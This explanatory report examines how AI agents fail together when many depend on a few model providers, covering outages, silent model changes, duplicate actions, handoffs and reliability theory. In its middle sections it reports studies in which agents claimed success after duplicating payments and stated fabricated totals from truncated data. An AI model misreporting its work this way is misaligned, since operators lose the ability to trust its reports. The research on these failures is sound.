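# Correlated failure when many AI agents depend on a few model providers

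## How AI agents depend on model providers

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out a series of actions using tools, with little human input between steps. Companies use agents for tasks such as writing software and answering customers. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, usually hosts the model and sells access to it over the network, and most agents cannot work without that access. Since a handful of providers serve most business customers, agents that belong to unconnected organisations can fail at the same time and for the same reason. Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

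### From one task to many calls

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works out the steps of a task itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring agents, adds to its definition that the software takes "consequential actions". For example, an agent may move money or delete files before anyone checks.

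Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The shop's harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory and tools, combines the complaint with the shop's rules and a list of available tools. It then makes a model call by sending this text to an endpoint, a network address at which a provider serves one model. The model replies with text, in this case a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the record and makes a second call. The second reply is a request for the refund policy, the third is an instruction to the payment system to return the money, the fourth contains an email to the customer, and the fifth reports that the job is done. This refund takes five calls, and a coding agent working on a large program can make hundreds. In the simplest arrangement, the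 model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole record each time and the calls grow longer as the task goes on.

The industry measures AI model traffic in tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. Agents generate 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach hundreds of models, about seven times as many as people generate directly. These figures come from *2026* (2026), the yearly market report of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

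Most of these agents may not run unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examined token use among business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, token use would be spread more evenly across the week. The pattern would be consistent with employees starting most agent tasks during working hours, and each task then making many model calls. If so, agents at unrelated firms are mostly active at the same time, and a provider fault on a weekday would disrupt many of them at once.

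### The layers beneath a call

Several systems lie between the shop's harness and the chips that run the model. Many firms place a gateway directly after the harness, which passes model calls to one of several providers. Gateways are appealing because engineers can change models by editing a single line of code (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). The call then reaches the provider, where a login system checks the customer's credentials and a routing system picks a group of machines. On those machines, serving software holds the model in memory, groups incoming requests into batches and generates the replies. The building that houses the machines may belong to the provider, to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or to another landlord (the account of outages at several providers includes a lease in Memphis). All of these systems depend on electricity,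 cooling and network links.

Unrelated firms can share any of these layers. Each layer has its own failure domain, the set of components that a single fault can bring down, and these domains do not always match company boundaries. A bug in a popular harness affects the firms that installed it, whichever model they call. A fault in serving software affects every customer of the models that run on it. A power failure can affect two competing providers if both rent space in the same building. Customers can also reach some models either directly or through a cloud company. A firm that arranges both routes can keep working during a login fault at the provider, because the routes use separate login systems, but a flaw in the model affects both.

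Much of this shared dependence is hard to see. The previous edition of the Menlo Ventures report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made and built the rest. A shop might buy its refund agent from one software company and its bookkeeping agent from another without learning that both call the same endpoint. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain of developers who train models, deployers who adapt them, and users, and argue that no single party has a complete picture of how the system works. If so, there may be nobody who can tell a firm whether it shares a failure domain with its competitors or with its own backup.

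### Four ways the dependency fails

A provider's service can stop even when the servers that run the model are working. If the provider's login system breaks, the shop's requests never reach those servers, so the refund agent halts, along with every other agent that uses the same login system.

More often, the service slows down or returns errors for some requests while answering others. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in 2026 that around 5% of its customers' model requests fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. Either the provider runs out of capacity or the customer reaches its usage limit with the provider. The shop's agent would get a "busy" message, or wait a minute for a reply that normally takes two seconds. When the provider's own machines are full, the cause is the combined demand of many customers, so the errors tend to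 affect many of them at once.

A silent change is a change in what an endpoint returns that the provider does not tell users about. For example, a provider might install faster serving software, after which a model that handles a shop's refunds begins to approve some that the shop's rules exclude. The model's name stays the same, and every reply still arrives on time and in the right format. Some providers offer a pinned version, a dated model name that they say will keep serving the same model, but customers have to trust that it does.

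Finally, a provider can withdraw a model that the shop may have spent months adjusting its instructions to. Calls to the old name then return an error. If the provider gives long notice, the shop can handle the change as routine maintenance. A withdrawal without notice looks at first like an outage, but waiting does not bring the model back.

After a stop, an error or a withdrawal, the harness can detect that no answer came, so it can try again, call another model or hand the case to a person. A wrong answer gives no such signal. Silent changes to a model mostly cause wrong answers. A model that nobody has changed also makes ordinary mistakes, and every agent that uses it is liable to repeat them when given the same question. A second model helps with missing answers as long as it is running, even if it makes the same mistakes as the first. It helps with wrong answers only if its mistakes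 are different and somebody compares the two models' answers or checks the result in some other way.

### How concentrated the market is

Three companies receive nearly all the money that businesses spend on model calls. Menlo Ventures put the 2026 shares at 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google, or 95% in total. Its report is based on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers that the polling firm Morning Consult carried out in September 2026, according to a Chinese press account, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

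Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first and has invested in it. An earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, ranks OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. These investments may not explain the disagreement, because the samples also differ. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The two firms' findings on concentration are similar. Executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold a combined 89% in 2026.

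Another figure in circulation is that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers, but it comes from a survey that did not count deployments. The claim appears in Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. Such dependence concerns insurers because one defect could bring claims from many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues cite Tully and colleagues, who put the three providers' combined share at 88% (Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%). For these figures, Menlo Ventures asked 495 US decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each application, and compared the results with published accounts. The report's method note describes the result as an estimate of dollars spent, but its main text calls it usage.

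The choice of unit matters because spending is so uneven. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) calculates from Ramp's payment records that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A share of spending therefore mostly reflects a few very heavy users. When Menlo Ventures (2025) measured production use instead of spending in mid-2025, the same three companies had a 77% share. In the 2026 report, open-source models, which anyone can download and host, account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, which leaves the big three with at most roughly four fifths of usage. The 88% figure also wasn't specific to agents. Tully and colleagues judged that only 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments were true agents in late 2025; most of the others followed a fixed sequence of steps around a model call.

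Counts of customers look different again, because one customer can use several providers. Kharazian reports that 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least half of the paying firms must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp sells tools for managing AI spending, and its records miss firms that get Google's models bundled with office software. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from the company's monitoring customers, gives OpenAI a 63% share and says that Google and Anthropic gained 20 and 23 percentage points in a year. Google and Anthropic must each hold at least the share they gained, so the three shares total more than 100% and the groups of users must overlap.

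The best available count for agents is small. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 companies that named their main platform for building and running agents in August 2026. OpenAI was the main platform for 33%, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%. Their combined 68% is well below their share of model spending, but the survey asked about the software around the model, and a company can run one provider's model on another's platform. VentureBeat, the news site behind the survey, also runs industry events on the subject.

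This evidence suggests that a fault at one of two or three companies would affect a large part of business AI use, but it is not enough to say precisely what percentage of agents would be affected.

### How often customers switch

Customers replace models often and providers less often. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider within the year, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed provider. Later surveys do not report changes of provider separately. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past twelve months, but that figure does not distinguish new providers from new versions.

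Sources disagree on how hard it is to switch model providers. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) argues that little keeps customers from leaving, and notes that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. In a survey by IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, about 70% of executives said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026), a Japanese trade report.

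Part of the disagreement probably comes from two meanings of "switch". It can mean opening an account with a second provider, which takes minutes, or moving a working application, which often takes weeks. Of the companies in Marshall's report that had replaced a model, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it about as simple as changing settings. Engineers fit their instructions, tools and tests to the model they began with, and a new one "just maybe acts differently", as Ben Kus of the software company Box told Marshall.

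Even after that work, 45% of the replacements either lowered performance and forced the company to rework the application, or ended with a return to the old model. Those companies chose when to switch, but a shop that redirects its refund agent during an outage doesn't have weeks to test the new model, and the agent may give wrong answers instead of none.

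## What a failed or altered model call does to a running agent

Suppose the shop learns that ten customers received faulty lamps, and tells its agent to refund them. The agent makes four model calls per customer, to look up the order, transfer the money, send an email and mark the case as closed, so the batch takes forty calls. Money moves only when the harness carries out an instruction, so repeating a failed model call doesn't pay anyone twice. The danger is that the harness loses its record of which instructions it has carried out.

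### Errors and checkpoints

Say the agent has paid seven customers and emailed six of them when the next model call returns an error. If the harness still has its record of the task in memory, it can retry the call until the provider recovers, then continue with the seventh email. If it gives up and shuts down, the record is lost, and an employee who restarts the batch from the beginning will pay seven customers twice and email six of them twice.

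A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's progress from which the harness can resume. Its value depends on when the harness saves it. If the harness pays the seventh customer and crashes before saving, the checkpoint shows that customer as unpaid, and the harness pays them again when it resumes. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the checkpoint shows a payment that never happened.

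Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested checkpoints in five widely used agent frameworks, which are software kits for building harnesses. CrewAI is documented to resume "without re-running completed work", but it repeated completed actions after a restore. LangGraph avoided repeats after a planned pause, such as waiting for a manager's approval, but not after a crash. A third, pydantic-graph, could not resume at all after a crash mid-step. Khan's tests used scripted steps with no language model, so a better model would not remove these problems. When an outage ends, an automatic restart and an employee may both resume the same task. When several processes resumed one paused task at the same moment, the waiting action usually ran once for each process.

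### Timeouts, rate limits and repeated actions

When a model call times out, the harness stops waiting for a reply. The provider may have generated the reply and charged for it, but the harness has not received or acted on it, so it can safely send the call again. The second reply may differ from the first.

A timeout from the payment system is harder to resolve, because the transfer may have gone through. An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a case as closed is idempotent, but sending an email or making a bank transfer is not. Developers can make a transfer safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to the instruction. If the payment system has already acted on an instruction with that label, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Keys also keep the shop from paying twice when a batch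 restarts after a model outage, as long as the restarted batch sends the same labels.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much keys help by running 25,930 simulated business tasks, including billing and refunds, in which agents were told to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models usually checked what had happened before trying again. They duplicated an action in only 0.5% of cases when it had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of cases when the first request was still in transit. Checking cannot solve this problem because a late request looks lost until it arrives, so an agent that always resends lost requests will also resend some late ones. Once every simulated service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reported success in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so the shop might not discover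 a double payment until it checks its bank statement.

A key fails if the retry carries a different one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that the software computes from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. After an outage longer than that window, the same refund would get a new key. A refund with a slightly different description would also get a new key, and *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents do write different instructions after resuming from a checkpoint. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action. In this case, the key could be the order number plus the name of the recall.

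Preventing duplicate actions does not tell the shop whether an action went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software and replayed its actions. With basic safeguards, 117 of 200 actions happened twice. None did with a fuller set, which included keys, a log of intended actions, and reconciliation, in which the software checks the outside system to see which actions were completed. Without reconciliation there were still no duplicates, but the outcome was unknown after all 100 crashes that came just after an action. In the refund batch, no customer would be paid twice, but the shop could not tell whether the eighth had been paid. Li proves that resending with the same key until a confirmation arrives would remove this uncertainty, if the service honours keys. Xu's full set of safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh.

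A rate limit usually does less harm. The provider refuses the call without processing it, often specifying how long to wait, so retrying doesn't duplicate any work. The batch pauses with eight customers paid and two waiting. The harness should wait before retrying, because immediate retries can add to the load on a struggling service (retry amplification). During a long pause, the ninth customer may complain and an employee may pay them by hand. The agent will then pay them again when it resumes unless it checks the account first.

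### Truncated replies and changed models

Suppose the model begins the batch by listing the ten customers and the amounts, but its reply breaks off after the sixth entry. If the harness accepts this list as complete, the agent pays six customers and reports that it has finished. The other four get nothing, and no error appears. Rerunning the whole batch would pay them, but without idempotency keys it would also pay the first six again.

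Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38% of runs ended in a false answer that the agent stated as fact. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, only 15% of runs ended in a false answer, and in 78% the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

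A silent change can leave a batch inconsistent. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that use several providers, includes silent changes made when capacity is scarce, such as routing requests to a smaller version of the model. Suppose this happens after the fifth refund, and the smaller version adds delivery charges that the shop's rules exclude. The first five customers get $40 and the last five get $45. The record is intact and every action succeeded, so there is no failed step to repeat. Rerunning the batch could pay some customers twice. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with a different amount causes an error. But if the software computes the key from the amount, the first five customers get a new key and a second payment.

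Agents are also worse at noticing errors of this kind. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault into each of about 1,300 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The 59% figure overstates their detection of wrong values, because agents also reported problems in 27% of trials with no injected fault. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference.

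In both experiments the fault was in a tool's output, and a working model was available to detect it. When the model's own reply is wrong, the harness has to detect the error, for example by comparing the length of the list with the number of customers. People may take a long time to notice. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, judged that 53% of 36 verifiable failures of automated systems came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. These failures were drawn from court documents, regulatory filings and similar sources, so they are not a representative sample, and possibly few of them involved a changed model.

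### When another model takes over

If an outage lasts, the shop may send the rest of the batch to a different model. The substitute receives only the record that the harness sends. Suppose the seventh customer's entry ends with "transfer requested". The shop wrote its instructions for the first model, which treated such an entry as paid. The substitute may treat it as unpaid and order a second transfer.

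The substitute model must first receive the record. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated the loss of the main provider 750 times during chats. The substitute could recall a fact from earlier in the chat in 99.2% of cases when it received the full history, but almost never when it received only the latest message. Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway vendor Metriqual, describe sending only the latest message as the industry standard. However, they also say that existing gateways such as LiteLLM forward the identical request, which would normally include the history. Recalling a name or a date is also much easier than finishing a task that another model started.

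Even a full record can mislead the model that takes over. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through programming tasks, over 58,000 runs. The stronger Claude model solved 79% of the tasks alone, but only 69% when it took over from the weaker one with the complete record. For a pair of GPT models, the figures were 84% and 68%. Deleting the record but keeping the edited files raised the results to 72% and 80%, which suggests that the weaker model's reasoning had misled the stronger one. Weaker models that took over from stronger ones did better with the record than without it. The shop cannot safely delete its record, because edited files show what a programmer has done, but an agent without a record has to look up a payment to know it was made.

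All of those switches stayed within one company's models. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, also tried successors from other developers. They interrupted programming tasks at 181 points and gave the successor either the files alone or the files with notes or a log. Notes and logs cut the typical number of steps by 20% to 59%. Of the 110 tasks that still needed work, successors with only the files finished 14% to 24%, and those with the best form of record still finished only 24% to 28%.

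### How likely an interruption is

A long task is much more likely to be interrupted by an outage than a single request is. If outages start at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one starts during a task of t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). At four outages a month, or one every 180 hours on average, an eight-hour task has a 4.3% chance of being interrupted, and a ten-second request has a 0.0015% chance.

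The rate of four a month is an assumption. OpenAI's *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs* (2026) reported a full outage on November 11, and OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported a partial failure on December 4. These status notices show that agent services fail, but two are not enough to estimate a rate.

The formula also leaves out requests that arrive during an outage. If each outage lasts an hour, the service is down for 4 of the month's 720 hours, and about 0.56% of requests fail as a result. These failures are nearly all of the risk to a short request, and they do little harm because no work has begun. Without checkpoints, an outage that hits an eight-hour task destroys four hours of work on average. Saving every fifteen minutes reduces the average loss to under eight minutes, but the chance of an interruption stays the same.

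If each call succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all forty calls in the refund batch succeed with probability 0.999^40, or about 96%. At the failure rate of around 5% that Datadog reported, that probability would be 13%. One retry per failed call would raise it to 90%, and two retries would raise it to more than 99%, if retries also fail independently.

An outage breaks that assumption, because a retry a few seconds later fails for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 firms each run one eight-hour batch at a time, with a model call every twelve minutes. If 0.1% of calls fail independently, about 39 of the 1,000 batches hit an error, at scattered times, and nearly all recover on a retry. Now suppose the same 0.1% comes from a single 43-minute outage each month. The outage affects fewer batches over the month, about 1.2% compared with 3.9%, but all 1,000 batches running at the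 time stop together, and no retry works until the service returns. The average success rate is 99.9% in both cases, so a firm that tracks only that rate cannot tell which risk it faces.

### Experiments that inject faults into agents

Most experiments on how agents handle failure break the tools and leave the model running, and the recovery rates they report vary widely. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) made 15% to 20% of tool calls fail. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while agents that also reflected in writing on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) injected faults with a probability of 20% into the work of 15 models, and most were nearly as accurate as they were without faults. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios with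 faulty tools and the weakest passed 77. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model.

The type of fault probably explains much of this spread. Many of the faults Kaynar and colleagues injected were permanent, so the agent had to find another route, and some came with no error message. The scores also measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues compared each model with its own results on working tools, so tasks a model could never do did not count against it.

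AgentChaos, a testing kit from 2026, alters the replies that an agent receives from the model, in one call, the first three, a random 30% or all of them. Averaged over its fault settings, the share of programming problems solved fell by 49 percentage points for MapCoder, which works through fixed stages, and by 19 points for AutoGen, which writes code, runs it and revises it. MapCoder lost 46 to 49 points on these problems with each of four models, while three other agents lost 15 to 24, which suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the design of the harness, the software that connects the model to its task. When every call was faulty, the loss reached 62 points. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied errors in the computation that produces the replies. Agents recovered from 3% to 26% of malformed tool calls, and never from runaway output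 that contained no usable instruction.

AgentChaos comes closest to simulating an outage, but its documentation shows an injected server error reaching the agent as the text of an ordinary reply. In a real outage, the harness would get an error code or no answer, which is easier to detect. AgentChaos also tests agents on programming, mathematics and exam questions, where starting again doesn't affect any customers.

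None of these experiments cuts off the model partway through a task that moves money or sends messages, then counts the actions left undone or done twice. Some excluded the closest natural examples, which were runs where the model itself was unavailable. Kraishan dropped two models after repeated rate-limit failures, and Li excluded and reran any task that ended in a gateway error after eight attempts. These exclusions were reasonable in studies of tool faults.

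## Reliability theory and arguments about monoculture

A shop with one AI agent that handles refunds mostly needs to know how often the agent fails. An insurer, or a company that runs a thousand agents, also needs to know how many will fail at once.

### What correlation does to a fleet

Suppose each of n agents has a probability p of being out of action at a given moment. The average number out of action is np, whether or not the failures are related. To find the spread around that average, score each agent 1 if it has failed and 0 if it is working. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two scores, their covariance is rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

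Variance of the number failing = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

For 1,000 agents that are each out of action 1% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation r | Average number failing | Standard deviation | Independent agents with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the fleet's failure rate is as unpredictable as that of ten independent agents, and adding more agents barely changes this.

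If every failure costs the same, the expected cost is the same in all four rows. Correlation raises the expected cost when only a limited number of failures can be handled at once. Suppose temporary staff can take over from 40 agents at a time. If failures are independent, more than 40 agents will almost never fail together. At a correlation of 1, all 1,000 agents fail together 1% of the time, leaving 960 with no one to take over from them.

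Two fleets of agents with the same correlation r can have very different worst moments. For example, r could be 0.1 in two fleets of 1,000 agents. In the first, all the agents are down about 0.1% of the time, and around nine are down at any other moment. In the second, about 109 agents are down 9% of the time, and none are down otherwise. The average and standard deviation of the number of agents down are about the same in both fleets, but all the agents fail at once only in the first.

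Provider outages are closer to the first pattern. If every agent uses one provider, and that provider is down 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 99.5. With two equal providers that fail independently, it falls to 70, and with three, to 57. The real market is less even. If agents followed the spending shares that Menlo Ventures reported for 2026, and a fourth provider served the remaining 5%, the standard deviation would be about 64, only slightly lower than with two equal providers.

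### Causes that two providers share

These figures assume that providers fail independently. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, which sometimes fail alongside the equipment they are meant to replace. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed fraction of each component's failures to a shared cause. *Beta Factor Model*, a PTC software manual, explains that the model assumes this cause disables every component in the group. Engineers usually write the fraction as β, but this report uses c to avoid confusion with the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong.

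Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 0.005² of the year, or about 13 minutes. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each provider's downtime (c = 10%), it takes both down for 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours. Their independent outages overlap for another 11 minutes, for a total of about four and a half hours.

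In the second case, a backup provider still removes about nine tenths of the shop's downtime. Adding a third provider would remove only about 11 more minutes, because the shared cause disables all three. Halving c would remove more than two hours, so a firm that already has two providers may gain more from finding out what they have in common than from adding a third.

The 10% is an illustration. Nuclear engineers estimate the shared fraction from records by dividing the number of failure events that disabled several components by the total number of failure events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 1.07% for joint failures of two pumps in one category. An event that disables both pumps counts as a failure of each, so this corresponds to a c of about 2%. The paper's figure varies by cause and was 3.47%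 for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures, 1.94% for human error and 1.52% for design faults. At a c of 2%, the two providers would be down together for about an hour a year, but there is no particular reason to expect providers to behave like pumps.

Even in the nuclear industry, data on common-cause events are becoming scarce. US plants had 164 such events between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates more difficult.

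Engineers must also decide which components to group together. They usually group those with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine and environment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can lead to overestimates of shared failure. Two model providers might rent space in the same building but run separate login systems. A single value of c would then be too low for power failures and too high for login faults.

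Ma and colleagues distinguish the failure of redundant digital systems from the failure of one digital system that many other components need. For the second kind, they recommend that engineers build the dependence directly into their model of the plant. A thousand agents that call one endpoint have this kind of dependence, so they will all stop if it fails, whatever the value of c. Estimating c matters for predicting whether a backup would fail at the same time.

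Small values of c are hard to confirm. With hour-long outages, the two providers' outages would overlap about once every 2.3 years if they were independent, and almost five times a year if c were 10%. A year or two of records would usually be enough to tell these apart. If c were 1%, overlaps would come about once every 14 months, and distinguishing that from independence would probably take well over a decade. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

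### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, and researchers have tested that assumption directly at lower levels of reliability. The method resembles asking several models the same question, so it is a useful precedent for wrong answers from AI agents.

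*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

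The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

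Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that the tests were inadequate and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

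In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whenever enough programs fail together. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on. That study had tested for independence and reached the same conclusion as they had.

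The reply seems convincing on independence, but the experiment doesn't show that using several versions is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it did. According to figures in their reply, groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program, a 17-fold improvement. I calculate from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have given a roughly 600-fold improvement.

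*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two groups repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in 2026 and that both found substantial shared failure. One of the two studies is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

### Why separate mistakes coincide

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained that programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of refund requests are ambiguous, and every model gets 40% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 4.9% of all requests. If their mistakes were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.24% of requests. Instead, they are both wrong on 1.6%, nearly seven times as many, even though neither model influences the other.

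In general, if the difficulty of an input is the proportion of programs that fail on it, then:

Probability that two programs both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. The correlation r in the fleet formula is the variance of difficulty divided by p(1 − p), which is about 0.29 for the refund requests. This value applies to agents that receive the same request. Agents with unrelated customers would make mistakes at different times, unless something like a product recall led customers of many shops to ask the same hard question at once.

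Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 for each program and a spread of difficulty they considered plausible. The vote needed 17 programs, whereas a calculation that assumed independent failures gave five. On an input that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

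A backup helps more if it tends to fail on different inputs from the system it backs up. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between how difficult inputs are for one method and how difficult they are for the other. This covariance can be negative, so two such programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. In the shop example, a fixed rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment would work even when a complaint is ambiguous, but it would catch only one kind of mistake. Ghanem similarly notes that conventional checking tools can restore independence only for the types of fault they cover.

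### The argument against software monoculture

In 2003, the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors applied similar reasoning to the whole computer market in *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others. Infected machines could then attack the rest faster than anyone could repair them. They also argued that Microsoft's tight integration of its products made the products more complex, which led to more flaws, and made it harder for customers to leave. They wanted governments to encourage a mix of systems. A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft published the paper, but the argument does not depend on that.

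One objection to diversity is that a company with two operating systems has to maintain both, and an attacker who needs only one way in can choose the weaker. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued that a standard system is easier to configure safely, and that software can supply some diversity automatically. For example, an operating system can arrange its memory differently on each machine, so that an attack written for one machine fails on the next. They therefore considered a monoculture with automatic diversity a sensible defence.

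The failure of CrowdStrike's security software on July 19, 2024 tested both positions, although no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software, and they crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but airlines, hospitals and banks had already lost services, and some took days to recover. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

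The CrowdStrike outage supports Geer's point that identical software can fail everywhere at once. It also shows that market share is a poor predictor of damage, because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depended on. The shared component was a security product, and Windows machines without it kept working. A company that counted only its operating systems would have missed the risk, much as a company that counts only its model providers can miss a shared gateway or data centre.

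Automatic diversity would probably not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage. Rearranging memory protects a machine by turning a break-in into a crash, and here the crash was the harm. A gradual release would have helped a great deal, because CrowdStrike could have sent the file to a small group of machines first and stopped when they crashed. It introduced staged releases afterwards. A model provider can release new serving software the same way. Its customers would still depend on one company, but a bad update would reach fewer of them before somebody noticed.

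Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It discusses agents within a single organisation, where one manager could choose to vary the models, but no manager has that control across unrelated firms.

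### When a more accurate shared model lowers welfare

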